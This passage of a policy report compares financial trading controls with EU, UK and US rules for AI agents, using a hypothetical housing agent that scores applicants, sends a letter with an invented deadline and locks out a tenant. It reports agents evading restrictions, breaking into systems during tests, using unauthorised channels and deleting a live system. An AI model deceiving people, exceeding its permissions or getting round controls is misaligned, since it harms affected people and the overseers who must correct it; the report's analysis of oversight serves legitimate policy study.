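Knight had time to prevent this. From 8.01 am, an hour and a half before the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but no program enforced the limit and the monitoring screen did not display it. While the router kept trading, technicians looked for the fault and removed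 the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those as well. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of what the failure had cost the firm, and made it hire an independent consultant. This was the SEC's first case under its market access rule (SEC, 2013), which had applied to Knight for over a year before the failure. The firm's compliance staff had listed its existing controls and checked that they worked, but had not asked what would happen if the router failed.

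### Who acts, on what signal and how fast

| Control | Who acts | Signal | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide circuit breaker | All US stock exchanges | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous close | 15-minute halt at 7% and 13%; rest of the day at 20% |
| Price bands for single shares | US stock exchanges | Price reaches the edge of a band around its recent average | Trades outside the band blocked at once; five-minute pause if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds |
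| Pre-trade limits, Rule 15c3-5 | Broker's systems | Order breaks a capital, price or size limit, or looks like a duplicate | Before the order reaches the exchange |
| EU real-time monitoring | Trading firm's staff | Unexpected trading by an algorithm | Alert within five seconds |
| EU kill function | Trading firm | An emergency, as the firm judges it | Immediate cancellation of unfilled orders |

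The market-wide breakers did not halt trading on the afternoon of the 2010 crash because the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, and the lowest threshold was then 10%. The thresholds in the table, which took effect in 2013, would have halted trading that afternoon. They halted trading on four days in March 2020. The two lower thresholds do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

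The SEC and the exchanges first introduced a rule that paused trading in a single share for five minutes after its price moved 10% within five minutes. Price bands replaced this rule from 2013. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes, and it is wider for smaller companies and low-priced shares. The earlier rule paused trading only after the price had moved, so a share could still trade at a penny, which the bands prevent.

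But bands limit the price of trades, not how much one firm can trade, so Knight could have lost a fortune while trading within them. Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, requires a broker to limit the total exposure of each customer and of the firm itself. The broker's systems must reject any order that would exceed those limits, has an implausible price or size, or seems to repeat an earlier one. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight had checks for erroneous orders, but the fault was in its router, and most of the checks came before orders reached it. Comparing the number of shares going into the router with the number coming out would have exposed the fault almost immediately.

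EU law also requires firms to test their algorithms and be able to stop them. Under MiFID II, the main EU law on trading, and its Delegated Regulation 2017/589, both in force since January 2018, a firm must test an algorithm away from the live market and then release it with preset limits on its orders and positions. Once a year, the firm must check that its systems can handle twice their recent peak message volume. It also needs a kill function that can cancel all its unfilled orders at every exchange. This lets the firm act before it has found the fault, which Knight's technicians thought they could not do.

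A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and a person usually has to decide to use it. If Knight's staff had been alerted after five seconds and had stopped the program one minute later, about 96,000 trades would still have gone through. Assuming the losses built up evenly, Knight would have lost about $11 million instead of $460 million. A person is far too slow to review each order but can still be quick enough to stop the program, if they have been authorized to do so.

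### Which conditions carry over to agents

These controls benefit from some features of markets that agents mostly lack. When a product trades on only one exchange, as E-Minis do, that exchange receives every order and can stop them all at once. Shares trade on many exchanges, but common rules apply a halt to all of them together. Records for shares are also harder to assemble. The CFTC collected its E-Mini data within weeks, whereas Berman says the SEC needed a dedicated team for three months to assemble the share records.

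An agent such as the housing association's sends its emails through one company, its payments through another and its door codes through a third, and no company sees what goes through the others. The wrapper, the program that carries out the agent's actions, is the closest equivalent to an exchange, since every action should pass through it. But OpenAI's agents found ways around their restrictions, so that may not always happen. A wrapper also handles only its own agent's actions, so if a thousand landlords' agents all turned the heating back up at six on a freezing evening, only the electricity company would notice.

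Markets also have prices, which show trouble within seconds and in a single unit. Payments are similar, because a program can add them up and compare the total with a limit. Machinery has temperatures and pressures, and engineers were setting limits on those long before anyone traded by computer. But when a lock shuts out the wrong man, the lock and its sensors are working normally, so the readings wouldn't reveal the mistake. Email is the worst case, because a limit on the number of messages would stop a flood of them but not the single letter containing the made-up deadline for Flat 14.

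Finally, exchanges can cancel trades, because a trade is an entry in a record between parties who accepted the cancellation rules in advance. In 2010 they cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so a sale at half price stood. Knight was also left with enormous losses on trades at more ordinary prices. A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment if the money is still there. The housing association can issue the tenant a new door code, but it can't restore the Friday night he lost or undo the letter's effect on the woman who accepted the flat.

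Pre-trade limits carry over best to AI agents, since they need neither a single exchange nor a price, and they block an action before it happens, so nothing has to be cancelled. A wrapper around the agent could cap its daily spending, refuse to pay the same invoice twice and allow only a few changes of door code an hour. Such limits are good at stopping an agent from repeating a mistake millions of times, but much worse at recognising a mistake. They would not have helped at Flat 14, where the agent made one payment, sent one letter and cancelled one code.

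### What financial regulators say about AI agents

Some brokers are already exploring agents that devise trading strategies and execute orders with varying amounts of human oversight, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*. FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, lists the risks of agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (December 2025), including acting without human approval, exceeding the authority that the user meant to give, and taking so many steps that nobody can trace the result. FINRA's post *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes.

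FINRA has not concluded that it needs new rules. InvestmentNews reports in *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* that FINRA expects its existing rules on supervision and record-keeping to apply when a firm uses AI. FINRA has asked firms for their views on agents, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that FINRA's 2026 oversight report only suggests measures that firms "may want to consider". Another law firm, Snell & Wilmer, claims in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) that a firm's obligations change materially once an AI system can act, which is a rather strong reading of the report's mild language.

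In Britain, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that trading models might take similar positions and make a shock worse, and might even learn that they profit from market stress. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms behave, has its own report, the Mills Review of AI in retail finance. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), the review identifies a possible gap between what AI systems decide and the regulator's ability to find a responsible person. The FCA had earlier suggested that it was unlikely to accept an AI's autonomy as a defence, but the review leaves the question to a future reform of liability. It also recommends that the FCA build its own AI agents to supervise firms and spot patterns that no single firm can see.

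These regulators seem less worried about halts and order limits than about supervision, which makes sense because a price band blocks a bad order whether it came from a person, a fixed program or a language model. The usefulness of testing depends much more on the system being tested. A test in 2005 would have shown that Power Peg no longer stopped, because the old code did the same thing every time. An agent can pass a test and later act differently on the same instructions, and Reed and colleagues doubt that reviewing its failures would help a regulator much in predicting the next one.

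They also argue that agents built on similar models could move together without any agreement between their owners. This risk is an old one, though shared models could well make it worse. They call it new because people who act alike do so intentionally, but in the crash of 2010, firms that had agreed on nothing withdrew within minutes of each other. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has asked for stress tests designed for AI by the end of 2026. To help with this risk, the tests would have to put several firms' agents into the same simulated market, whereas EU law makes each firm responsible for testing its own.

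## The EU AI Act and the laws beside it

Unlike trading rules, the European Union's AI Act applies across sectors, so it could in principle cover every step in an agent's chain of actions. EU legislators adopted it in 2024, when few agents were on the market, and amended it in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act bans a few practices, sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, and has separate requirements for general-purpose models, which can do many distinct tasks and be built into many systems. For other AI systems, it requires little beyond telling people that they are dealing with AI.

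### Applying the Act to Flat 14

Suppose the housing association is in an EU country and uses an agent that a software company built on another company's language model. The software company is the provider of the AI system, the association is the deployer, and the model's developer has duties of its own.

The agent easily meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The Act defines this as a system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence "physical or virtual environments". Cancelling a door code changes a physical environment, and paying a painter changes a virtual one. The definition doesn't mention people's minds, which are what content and recommendations mostly affect.

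High-risk status is harder to establish. One route is product law, which covers AI that is itself a regulated product (such as a medical device or a lift) or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent safety assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains in its recitals that the provider must intend a safety component to serve a safety function. A system meant only for automation, convenience or efficiency has no such function, so an agent that turns down radiators in empty flats to save energy probably doesn't qualify as a safety component.

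The other route depends on a list of uses in eight areas. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) names them as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the listed uses within each area count, though the Commission can amend the list.

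Two entries under essential services might cover the ranking of the sixty applicants, although housing is not itself one of the high-risk areas. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*, one entry covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance. The Act's recitals include housing assistance in this. The ranking would be high-risk if the association allocates social housing for a city, but not under this entry if it lets its own flats privately. The other entry covers evaluating a person's creditworthiness, whoever does it. A score based on income and rent history looks much like such an evaluation, though a landlord could argue that it is choosing a tenant, not lending money.

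A provider can exempt a listed system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless the system profiles people, as this agent does when it scores applicants. According to the European Commission, having a human approve the ranking would not change the agent's classification either, because human involvement does not alter a system's purpose.

The letter with the invented deadline comes under another part of the Act. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and deception. The ban on manipulation and deception does not depend on a system's intended purpose. Article 5 can apply to a purposefully deceptive technique that has the effect of distorting someone's behaviour, even if that was not the aim. The technique must also appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, lead her to a decision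 she would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

The made-up deadline was deceptive, but it would be hard to prove that the woman would have refused the flat without it, since even the persuasion researchers needed a control group to detect an effect. If the flat is decent, she has not suffered significant harm either, so the ban probably doesn't apply. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI probably does apply. With that disclosure, she would have known that an AI wrote the letter, but not that the deadline was false.

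### Why intended purpose is the weak point

A provider specifies its system's intended purpose in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This works well for a program that does only one thing, such as sorting job applications.

An agent's sales materials are more likely to describe a goal, such as keeping flats occupied. Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, which the user keeps, from solution autonomy, which the agent has. The intended purpose mostly covers the goal, but the high-risk part may be in the solution. The housing officer told the agent to let Flat 14 within a week, and the agent decided to score sixty people. If the provider's documents don't include scoring, the system may never be classed as high-risk, because the European Commission's draft doesn't count uses outside the intended purpose.

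Being on the list is also a poor indicator of how much damage an agent can do. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how Amazon's programming agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Programming is not a listed use, and AI in critical digital infrastructure is listed only if it is intended as a safety component. A tool that engineers use to write and install software could therefore take down the servers of many businesses without being classified as high-risk.

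### The Commission's draft guidelines

Until May 2026, a provider had some reason to keep its description of an agent vague because, as Gardhouse and colleagues note, it was unclear whether authorities could go beyond the stated purpose and consider how people actually used the agent. The draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May largely remove that advantage for general-purpose systems.

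The European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because those uses would then count as part of its intended purpose. This applies especially where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or advertising promote the excluded use, as when the terms rule out tenant selection but a demonstration video shows the agent ranking tenants.

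This deals well with evasive marketing, but it has two problems. First, any general assistant sold without exclusions would become high-risk, even one that a florist uses to answer email. Providers will probably avoid this by adding the same list of exclusions to all their materials, which would take most general-purpose agents out of the class again. Second, the draft calls for clearly worded exclusions but not for technical limits, so an agent whose documents rule out scoring people may still be able to score the people on a waiting list.

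The draft deals better with agents that combine several functions. Components that together serve a high-risk purpose count as one system, and the European Commission explicitly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by splitting tenant ranking into parts that look harmless. The rules don't cover functions that are genuinely separable, enter service independently and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

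The door lock is a difficult case under this test. The ranking and the letter are part of choosing a tenant, but the lock and the heating are not. If the software company sold building controls as a separate module, they would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, and so would the step that locked the outgoing tenant out. If one agent with one memory does everything, the better reading is that it is all one system, though the draft does not settle this.

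The guidelines are not final. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the consultation was open until 23 July 2026, and the Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* still referred to a draft in early September. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

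### Duties on the model and the code of practice

The duties on general-purpose models depend on what a model can do, so they avoid the problem of intended purpose. Every provider of such a model must document it and give companies that build on it the information they need. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations.

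A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, spells out these duties. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google; Meta is the best-known company to refuse. Under Article 55 of the Act, a provider can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but only official technical standards give it a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it complies unless someone shows otherwise. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, also reserves the presumption for standards, which do not yet exist for these models. Gardhouse and colleagues, however, write that following the code gives a company the presumption.

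Under the code, a provider must test its model as people will use it, including with tools and over long tasks. It must then model how harm could happen, allow a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must restrict the model or hold it back. The provider must also assign responsibility for risk, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides into risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Such a division might have helped at OpenAI, where staff let the test behind the Hugging Face attack continue despite an alarm.

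Every signatory with an advanced model must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The table compares these risks with the recent cases and Flat 14.

| Case | Domains | Closest required risk | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterrey | Digital, towards physical | Cyber offence | Good |
| Hugging Face and Medicare | Digital | Loss of control, cyber offence | Good for the behaviour, doubtful for an unreleased model |
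| The two software maintainers | Cognitive, to change software | Harmful manipulation, loss of control | Partial |
| San Francisco robotaxis | Physical | None | None |
| Flat 14 | Digital, cognitive and physical | None | None |

CBRN harm isn't in the table, but it also crosses domains, since it starts with information and ends with a weapon. The code's definition of manipulation concerns large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so it only partly fits the maintainers. The maintainer of a library as widely used as matplotlib might count as a high-stakes decision-maker, but the woman who accepted Flat 14 would not. It is doubtful whether the duties cover the unreleased model, because they mainly concern models on the EU market, although Article 55 also mentions risks from development.

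Providers must look for other systemic risks, but these have to be specific to the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Flat 14 case fails the first condition because a much weaker model could have sent the letter and cancelled the code. It would still fail that first condition if a thousand landlords used the same agent, even though the harm would then spread at scale.

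The code therefore covers cross-domain actions when they involve a serious attack or an escape from human control. It leaves ordinary harm to the rules on high-risk systems, which is sensible only if those rules apply. The code is less clear about harm from agents working together. Gardhouse and Oueslati point out that it recognises this risk but does not explain how to reduce it or whether model providers are responsible for it. Responsibility was easy to assign for the roughly 1,200 agents that shared a message board because they all belonged to OpenAI, but it would be much harder to assign with agents from twenty companies.

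### Rules for artefacts

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act regulates models and systems as artefacts with supposedly identifiable risks, whereas an agent's risk depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings. They also think that the Act divides responsibility among too many parties and that the authorities lack the capacity to monitor agents.

Their best example of the first problem is Article 15, which requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local policy, so no single decision is the accurate one. They also cite a study in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. That study dates from March 2023, before legislators had agreed on the final text, so the share may be different now.

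Their criticism of Article 9 is weaker. It requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, but only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the article leaves out harm that emerges from unforeseen interactions. Nobody at the software company could have foreseen the telephone call between the outgoing tenant and the caretaker, but moving dates often change, and making the agent ask the tenant before cancelling his code is ordinary design. Article 9 could therefore cover much harm of this kind, provided the agent is high-risk.

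Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding, overriding and stopping them. Gardhouse and colleagues find this naive, because an overseer may be unable to follow what an agent is doing in real time or to reverse it. That is true of the first minutes at Hugging Face, but less true of slower failures such as Flat 14, where the overseers mainly needed an alert. Gardhouse and Oueslati therefore want oversight to rely more on automated logging and anomaly detection, and less on human attention. Article 14 does not rule this out, and the technical standards could require it.

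### Responsibility in many hands

Model providers know most about a model's weaknesses, and deployers know most about where it will operate. Reed and colleagues add that a risk may arise only when several companies' work is combined, so none of them knows about it before the system is in use.

Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap in the Act because, in their reading, providers must design human oversight measures and tell deployers about them, but deployers do not have to put them into practice. This seems too strong, since Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include the oversight measures and Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures", which presupposes that they implement them. Gardhouse and colleagues may still be right that a vague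 instruction would not oblige a landlord to set up anything elaborate.

Article 25 has a more serious gap. Suppose the association had bought a general office assistant whose materials consistently exclude scoring people, and had used it to rank applicants anyway. By changing the purpose, the association would become the provider of a high-risk system that it didn't build. Article 25(2), as amended by the Omnibus, would then require the original provider to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give targeted access for testing. Gardhouse and colleagues think this partly solves the problem of shared responsibility.

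But they also note that the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk uses. A carefully worded exclusion therefore keeps the product out of the high-risk class under the draft guidelines and also ends the seller's duty to help a customer who ignores the exclusion. This is fair to a seller who means it, since exclusions would otherwise be worthless, but it leaves all the provider duties with a landlord who may have no software engineers. It is also unclear whether the landlord has changed the system's purpose at all if the agent came up with the scoring itself. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

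Enforcement is also divided between national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on high-risk systems, and the Commission's AI Office, which enforces those on general-purpose models. The Omnibus made the AI Office solely responsible for many systems whose developer, or another company in the same corporate group, also developed the underlying model. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, this change has applied since 2 August 2026. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions for regulated products, certain high-risk uses, financial institutions, law enforcement, border control and justice.

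The change helps when a company sells agents built on its own models, because one authority can examine both. It doesn't help with Flat 14, where the agent and the model come from different companies, so a national authority would oversee the agent and the AI Office would oversee the model.

### Capacity to monitor

Under the Act, providers mostly classify and assess their own systems. It does not require official approval before a system goes on sale. Providers report serious incidents only once they can establish a causal link to the AI. Authorities can investigate on their own initiative, but they need staff to do so.

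The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread across six units whose work also includes robotics and social uses of AI. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the experts who led the code's drafting wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone, and 200 for the Act as a whole. METR has 30 people for a much narrower job. Low pay makes hiring difficult. A senior technical specialist earns $52,000–109,000 at the AI Office, $126,000–175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute and $200,000–340,000 at METR.

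These figures make the lack of capacity the best-supported of the three criticisms. But access matters as well as headcount. Three outside investigators learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack in six days because OpenAI let them read the transcripts. The AI Office would not need a company's consent, because it has legal powers to demand information, which the Omnibus extended, according to CADE. A small team with good access could handle a few major incidents a year, but it could not check thousands of ordinary agents. That is the job of the national authorities, and many countries were still deciding how to staff theirs when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote.

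### Dates and fines after the Omnibus

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives most of the current dates and the highest fine. Articles 99 and 101 of the Act set the other fines. The maximum is the fixed sum or the share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but under Article 99 the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies.

| Rules | Apply from | Maximum fine |
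|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans, including manipulation | 2 February 2025 | €35 million or 7% |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (fines from 2 August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | €35 million or 7% |
| High-risk uses in the eight areas | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
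| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | €15 million or 3% |

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules mainly because the technical standards were late. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament, they had published one standard by October 2026, on quality management. The new dates will apply even if the other standards are still missing.

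Agents already in use may stay outside the Act for longer. Legal 500 explains that a high-risk system put into service before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A landlord could install an agent in November 2027 and give it control of the door locks a year later. Whether the Act then applies may depend on whether the new permissions count as a significant design change.

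### Liability, machinery and cyber resilience

Three other EU laws apply across many sectors, whether or not the AI Act classes a system as high-risk. One is the new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to bring in and which covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for damage from a defect, even if nobody was careless. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its link to the damage.

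If the man outside Flat 14 had fallen ill because his medicine was locked inside, he could bring a claim against the software company under the directive. He would have to show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, or persuade a court to presume it. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a miserable night, a hasty decision about a flat or a damaged reputation. It therefore protects people much better against physical harm than against cognitive harm. The housing association is not the manufacturer, so any claim against it would rest on national law.

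The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, covers digital actions with physical effects. Manufacturers must design a machine so that connecting another device to it, even remotely, does not create a hazard. They must also design control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to interfere with them. A water utility would want this sort of protection if an intruder got past the gateway that Claude found at Monterrey. But the regulation applies to machinery newly placed on the market, and waterworks keep their pumps for decades.

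The Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation, and it lets the Commission limit the AI Act's requirements for some products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. These limits save manufacturers from doing the same work twice, but the Commission will have to judge, product by product, whether the protection is equal.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements, from routers to operating systems. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duties started on 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reports go to a national cyber response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

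The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour reporting limit applies only to manufacturers and their own products, so it does not cover a delay like OpenAI's in reporting the flaw in the Medicare portal. If an agent broke into a European health portal through a flaw in commercial software, the software's maker would have to report the flaw within a day of learning about it. The company running the agent might know weeks earlier, but the Cyber Resilience Act would not require it to tell anyone.

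## Britain and the United States: existing regulators and existing law

Neither Britain nor the United States has an AI law that covers all sectors, like the EU's AI Act. In both countries, a company that uses an AI agent mostly has to follow the laws that would apply if its staff had done the work, and the same authorities enforce them. Britain has worked out more of the details, mainly because four of its regulators publish joint views on agents.

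### How Britain came to rely on existing regulators

Before AI agents were on sale, British governments had chosen to rely on existing regulators and existing law. A policy paper of July 2022, quoted in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), set out the principle of regulating the use of AI rather than the technology itself. In the same paper, the government asked regulators to prefer guidance and voluntary measures to new burdens on business. It had already conceded in its 2021 AI strategy that regulators in different sectors might contradict each other and that their responsibilities might overlap.

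The British government elected in 2024 also promised to regulate the development of the most advanced models, but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. In a 2026 analysis on Mondaq, a law firm considered an AI bill unlikely to appear in the next King's Speech, where the government announces its planned laws.

Four regulators had already set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) in 2020 to avoid contradicting one another. Its members are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety; and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The forum has no powers of its own, so each member investigates and fines under its own laws.

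### One shopping assistant, four regulators

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published *The Future of Agentic AI* on 31 March 2026 as a basis for discussion, not as policy. The paper explains how the DRCF's member regulators would divide oversight of an agent's conduct among themselves. They agree that existing British law covers AI agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce its owner's responsibility.

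Their example is a large retailer whose AI assistant recommends products, applies discounts, arranges refunds and changes orders within set spending limits. The ICO would ask how the assistant uses customers' data. If the assistant makes significant decisions about people by itself, such as whether to offer them credit, the retailer may have to involve a human who can genuinely change the outcome. The FCA's rules could apply if the assistant recommends store credit or insurance. The CMA would look at unfair contract terms, obstacles to getting a refund and any collusion with competitors over prices.

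Ofcom's role is less obvious. If a kettle is sold out and the assistant searches several other shops' websites for a substitute, it might count as a search engine under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. The retailer would then have to assess the risk of customers coming across illegal content or content harmful to children. The DRCF stresses that this would depend on the facts.

The regulators also describe a problem they call action bundling. An agent can collect someone's data, compare products, accept a contract, pay and pass the data to a courier almost at once, and the customer may not experience any of these as a separate decision. The regulators want clear thresholds at which an agent must ask a person for approval, but each regulator still deals with its own part of the bundle.

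The analysis on Mondaq describes the paper as strong on risks but light on remedies, because its proposed next steps are mostly more research and dialogue. It also argues that calling existing law adequate is in tension with describing harms that this law was not designed for. In April the forum went further in a blog post and said that the challenges of agents were outpacing existing oversight, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). That claim is compatible with calling existing law adequate, because a law can apply to an agent even when nobody can enforce it in time.

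### What the regulators ask of deployers

On 30 October the four regulators published DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on personal AI agents, which act for a consumer, for example by shopping. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that the regulators ask businesses to consider how consumers will know that an agent is acting for them and how they give it permission. The regulators also ask them to consider how to disclose commercial interests that influence the agent's recommendations, who is responsible for mistakes and how consumers can put them right. A business could fail to answer these questions without breaking any law.

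In guidance of 9 March, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) told businesses that they are responsible for what their agents do, even if another company designed or supplied them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Ashurst, another law firm, adds that the CMA treats an agent's acts like those of an employee and can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) wants organisations to record what an agent did and why. Where the risk is high, it also wants them to assess the effect on people's data beforehand.

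The FCA has no specific rules for AI agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA expects financial firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and to control the risks in real time. It has also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs.

### The data regulator's enquiries

On 8 October the ICO announced that it had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests of agents (Neely, 2026, *AI agents*). The announcement followed reports of agents getting around protections, using unauthorised communication channels and reaching outside systems. An ICO director said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". Ten of the largest model developers had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. The ICO had found nobody in breach,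 and its enquiries were continuing.

In the same announcement, the ICO admitted that current ways of training large models make it technically challenging to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising this with the government. It also opened a six-week call for evidence on agents.

In November, ICO director Malcolm (2026) explained in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* that an agent's access to data can change while it is in use, which may create security risks. People may also authorise an agent without understanding the risks of the permissions they give it. The ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

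A more basic limit is that the ICO can act only where personal data is involved. After the Medicare breach, Australia's privacy regulator had no right to a report once it seemed that the agent had not reached any patient records. If an agent broke into a British statistics portal in the same way, the ICO might likewise have little to investigate.

### Flat 14 under British law

Suppose the housing association is in England. The table assigns each of its agent's actions to the authorities most likely to be responsible.

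| Action | In the forum | Outside the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring sixty applicants | ICO | Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Paying the painter's deposit | FCA, through the bank | None |
| Sending the letter with the made-up deadline | CMA and ICO | Local trading standards officers |
| Cancelling the outgoing tenant's door code | ICO | Local council, Regulator of Social Housing, Housing Ombudsman |
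| Turning down the heating in an empty flat | None | None |
| Linking these actions into one chain | None | None, unless someone complains |

The letter is the clearest example of a single act that two forum members could investigate. The ICO could ask why the agent used notes on how quickly people had replied to earlier letters. The CMA would have the simpler case, because British consumer law lists practices that are always unfair, including falsely claiming that an offer is available only for a very limited time in order to get an immediate decision. The CMA would not have to prove that the woman would otherwise have refused the flat or that she suffered significant harm, both of which made the AI Act's ban on manipulation hard to apply. EU consumer law has a similar list, so in both Britain and the EU, older consumer law deals with this practice better than the AI Act does.

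The association did not need a financial licence for the payment because it was paying its own bill. The bank would have to decide whether to accept an instruction from an agent, and the software company might need authorisation if its product provides payment services to customers. According to The Paypers, the company would not be exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider.

The lockout mostly falls outside the forum's remit. The ICO could object that the agent relied on an inaccurate record and made a significant decision about the tenant without human involvement. But the council deals with unlawful evictions, and the association might argue in its defence that it reasonably believed he had left. The Housing Ombudsman comes closest to covering the whole week's events, since it can investigate how a landlord treated a tenant. It would act only after the man complained, and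 would have little reason to look at the letter to the next tenant.

Ofcom probably has no role, because the agent did not run a service on which members of the public search or share content. Nobody is responsible for the heating either, which does not matter if the flat really is empty. The serious gap is in oversight of the whole chain, because each authority could find its own part lawful or only slightly irregular.

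### The United States

American measures are more scattered. The federal government has relied on Executive Order 14409, a voluntary accord of 29 September 2026, and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law. The government also sent Anthropic an export-control directive in June. Illinois and California have their own audit laws. A voluntary accord gives a victim no right to sue, although the FTC can sometimes treat a company's broken public promise as deception.

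Members of Congress want to add to existing law to address two problems, the first of which is hacking by agents. On 1 October Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that if an agent hacks something, the bill could expose both its developer and the business using it to lawsuits and criminal charges.

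Besides Hugging Face, the law firm describes an attack in May on RubyGems, a registry where programmers share software. The attack involved hundreds of packages, and RubyGems had to pause new registrations. Independent researchers later linked it to a group of OpenAI agents, and OpenAI says it is investigating. Existing computer crime law generally requires someone to have intended the break-in, which is hard to show if a company only told its agents to pass a test. A law that made companies responsible for their agents' break-ins would address this, but it would not help Scott Shambaugh, because his attacker did not break into anything.

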